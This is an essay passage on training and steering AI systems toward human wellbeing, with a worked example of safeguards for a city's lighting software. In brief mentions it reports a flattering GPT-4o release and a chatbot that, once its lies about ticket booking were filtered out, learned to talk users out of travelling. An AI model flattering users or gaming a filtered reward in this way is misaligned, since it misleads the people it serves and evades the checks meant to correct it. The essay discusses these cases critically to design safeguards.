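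For chatbots, *Position* recommends an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Developers would ask volunteers days or weeks after a conversation whether it had helped, and could train the model to prefer conversations that people did not regret. Suppose someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a date's vague messages are a good sign. Each reassuring answer is pleasant, but together they may keep the person from looking honestly at the relationship for weeks. Ratings given after each answer would not reveal this, but the person might report it when asked later.

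Later answers are slow and expensive to collect, so *Position* also suggests training models to predict how a conversation will turn out, or scoring each reply for signs of good advice. Both are still proxies, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. In the proposed mode, users could overrule the chatbot and choose whether it should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them. *Position* concedes that default settings and labels would still steer people.

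*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further in leaving the goal to users. It argues that AI should actively support human flourishing, but warns against treating wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise, and proposes letting people and communities decide what flourishing means for them. This answers much of Nozick's objection, because someone who cares about truth more than comfort can say so. It doesn't fully answer Sen's, since people who have learned to want little may ask for little.

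Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a measure called Return on Flourishing. They divide the change in flourishing, *ΔF*, by the resources spent, *C*:

*RoF* = *ΔF* / *C*.

Such a ratio is dangerous because it favours cheap tricks. If a £1,000 change to a questionnaire's wording produced a false gain of 0.01, and £100,000 spent on better housing produced a real gain of 0.5, the wording change would have twice the return per pound.

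Ruan and colleagues therefore add conditions, such as comparing results with what would have happened otherwise and setting minimum levels that no group or aspect of life may fall below. They imagine a company whose AI raises output by 15% while its workers lose autonomy and financial security. Under their rules, the company would have to redesign the system before expanding it. They have not yet tested the measure in a real company. They want flourishing to become part of what AI systems optimise, but say their measure is not ready to serve as a reward function on its own.

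### Safeguards on a nightlife street

Suppose a city wants a calmer nightlife street. Software estimates tension from cameras and microphones and recommends lighting schemes. Nobody in Eindhoven showed that lights reduced aggression, so the city can't assume that any scheme will work.

An anonymous survey that the software never sees would help the city notice if tension readings fell while people felt no better. Staff could ask a random sample of visitors how their night had gone. A held-out measure like this helps only if a bad result can stop the project. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway.

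A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the city tries 20 useless schemes, and each has a 5% chance of passing the survey by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People also need a reason to answer honestly, and Stutzer knows of no method that rewards honesty about wellbeing. Most visitors would have little reason to lie, but a bar owner who feared earlier closing times might.

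The city could separate the effect of the lights from the effects of weather, exams and football by tossing a coin each night to choose between the old lights and the new ones. Random assignment is the best-supported safeguard here, but it is slow. Suppose the average answer varies by 0.3 points from night to night, and staff question 200 people a night whose answers vary by 2 points. The city would need about 40 nights to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 points. It would need about 350 nights, or more than three years of Fridays and Saturdays, to have the same chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 points. Questioning more people would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between nights.

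Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, as Frey and Gallus argued. The city could track visitors' answers, residents' sleep and the number of injuries that hospitals treat. It should not take a simple average of them, because a large gain in one could hide a loss in another. Ruan and colleagues describe a test of AI models that uses the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3. Setting a minimum level for each measure would be stricter. The city should choose the measures in advance, since a longer list gives it more chances to find one that looks good.

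All these measures could still improve if police patrols drove some visitors away, so the city has to count people who leave or stop answering. Before changing anything, it could recruit 1,000 residents, bar workers and young people from across the city, and keep contacting them even if they stop visiting the street. Suppose 800 of them later answer, with an average of 7. The true average for all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 5.6, if the other 200 would all have answered 0, to 7.6, if they would all have answered 10. That range is too wide to judge a lighting scheme, so the city would have to try hard to reach the missing people. Judging by the survey in Kazakhstan, such people can differ a good deal from those who answer.

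Limiting what the software may do can prevent some harms. The city could let it choose among five lighting schemes, all bright enough for safety, and give it no control over patrols, sensors or the list of people it counts. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about booking tickets, the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. But strict limits also exclude useful measures. A late-night bus might calm the street more than any lamp, but the software could not suggest one.

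Consent and a right to leave protect people from experiments they object to. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a study in which Facebook's feed responded for several months to feedback from users who had chosen to take part. A street can't offer the same choice, because everyone on it is under the same lamps. Signs would let visitors go elsewhere, but residents can't easily move house. The city could hold a local vote, which the Indonesian experiment suggests people would value for its own sake, but those who lost would still have to live with the result.

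The strictest safeguard is to use the score to evaluate changes but never to steer. Staff would choose a scheme for stated reasons, run it for a fixed period and publish the results, and no software would adjust the lamps in response. Stutzer recommends something similar for governments. He hopes people will keep answering honestly if wellbeing surveys inform policy without becoming performance targets, but he cites no test of this. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes a system that worked partly in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, assessing the wellbeing needs of a university's students and staff to inform action by the community.

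Evaluation can gradually become optimisation. If the city keeps every scheme that scores well and drops the rest, it is optimising the score, but with one decision a year instead of thousands a day. The slower pace is much safer, because the city tries so few schemes and residents have time to object.

### What the city would still have to decide

Even with all seven safeguards, the city might just move the trouble elsewhere. Someone who finds the new lights unpleasant may start a fight two streets away. The panel would record this only if it included people who live there, and the city can't know in advance where the trouble will go.

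Residents may also get used to bad conditions. If noise has disturbed their sleep for ten years, they may no longer mention it when someone asks about their lives. Measuring their sleep would help, but the city would then have to decide whether a harm that people have stopped complaining about still counts.

The city also has to make sure its own officials follow the rules, because they want the project to succeed and may control the survey's budget. An independent statistics office could run the survey and publish the results whatever they were, but the council would still decide whether to act on them.

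Better data can't settle whether the residents' evenings matter more than the visitors'. Suppose that closing the bars an hour earlier would raise the life satisfaction of 300 residents by 0.4 points for a year, a gain of 120 WELLBYs. If 5,000 regular visitors each lost 0.03 points, the total loss would be 150 and the bars should keep their current hours, but if each lost 0.02, the loss would be 100 and the bars should close earlier. The decision depends on a difference of 0.01 points, while the average of 5,000 answers with a standard deviation of 2 points has a typical error of about 0.03.

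Even if the city knew the exact figures, it would have to decide whether many tiny losses can outweigh a large gain for a few people. Under Layard's rule, they can. Ruan and colleagues propose a minimum level for each group, which might protect the residents' sleep whatever the total. Frey and Stutzer would let the citizens decide, but visitors far outnumber residents, so the result could depend on who gets to vote.
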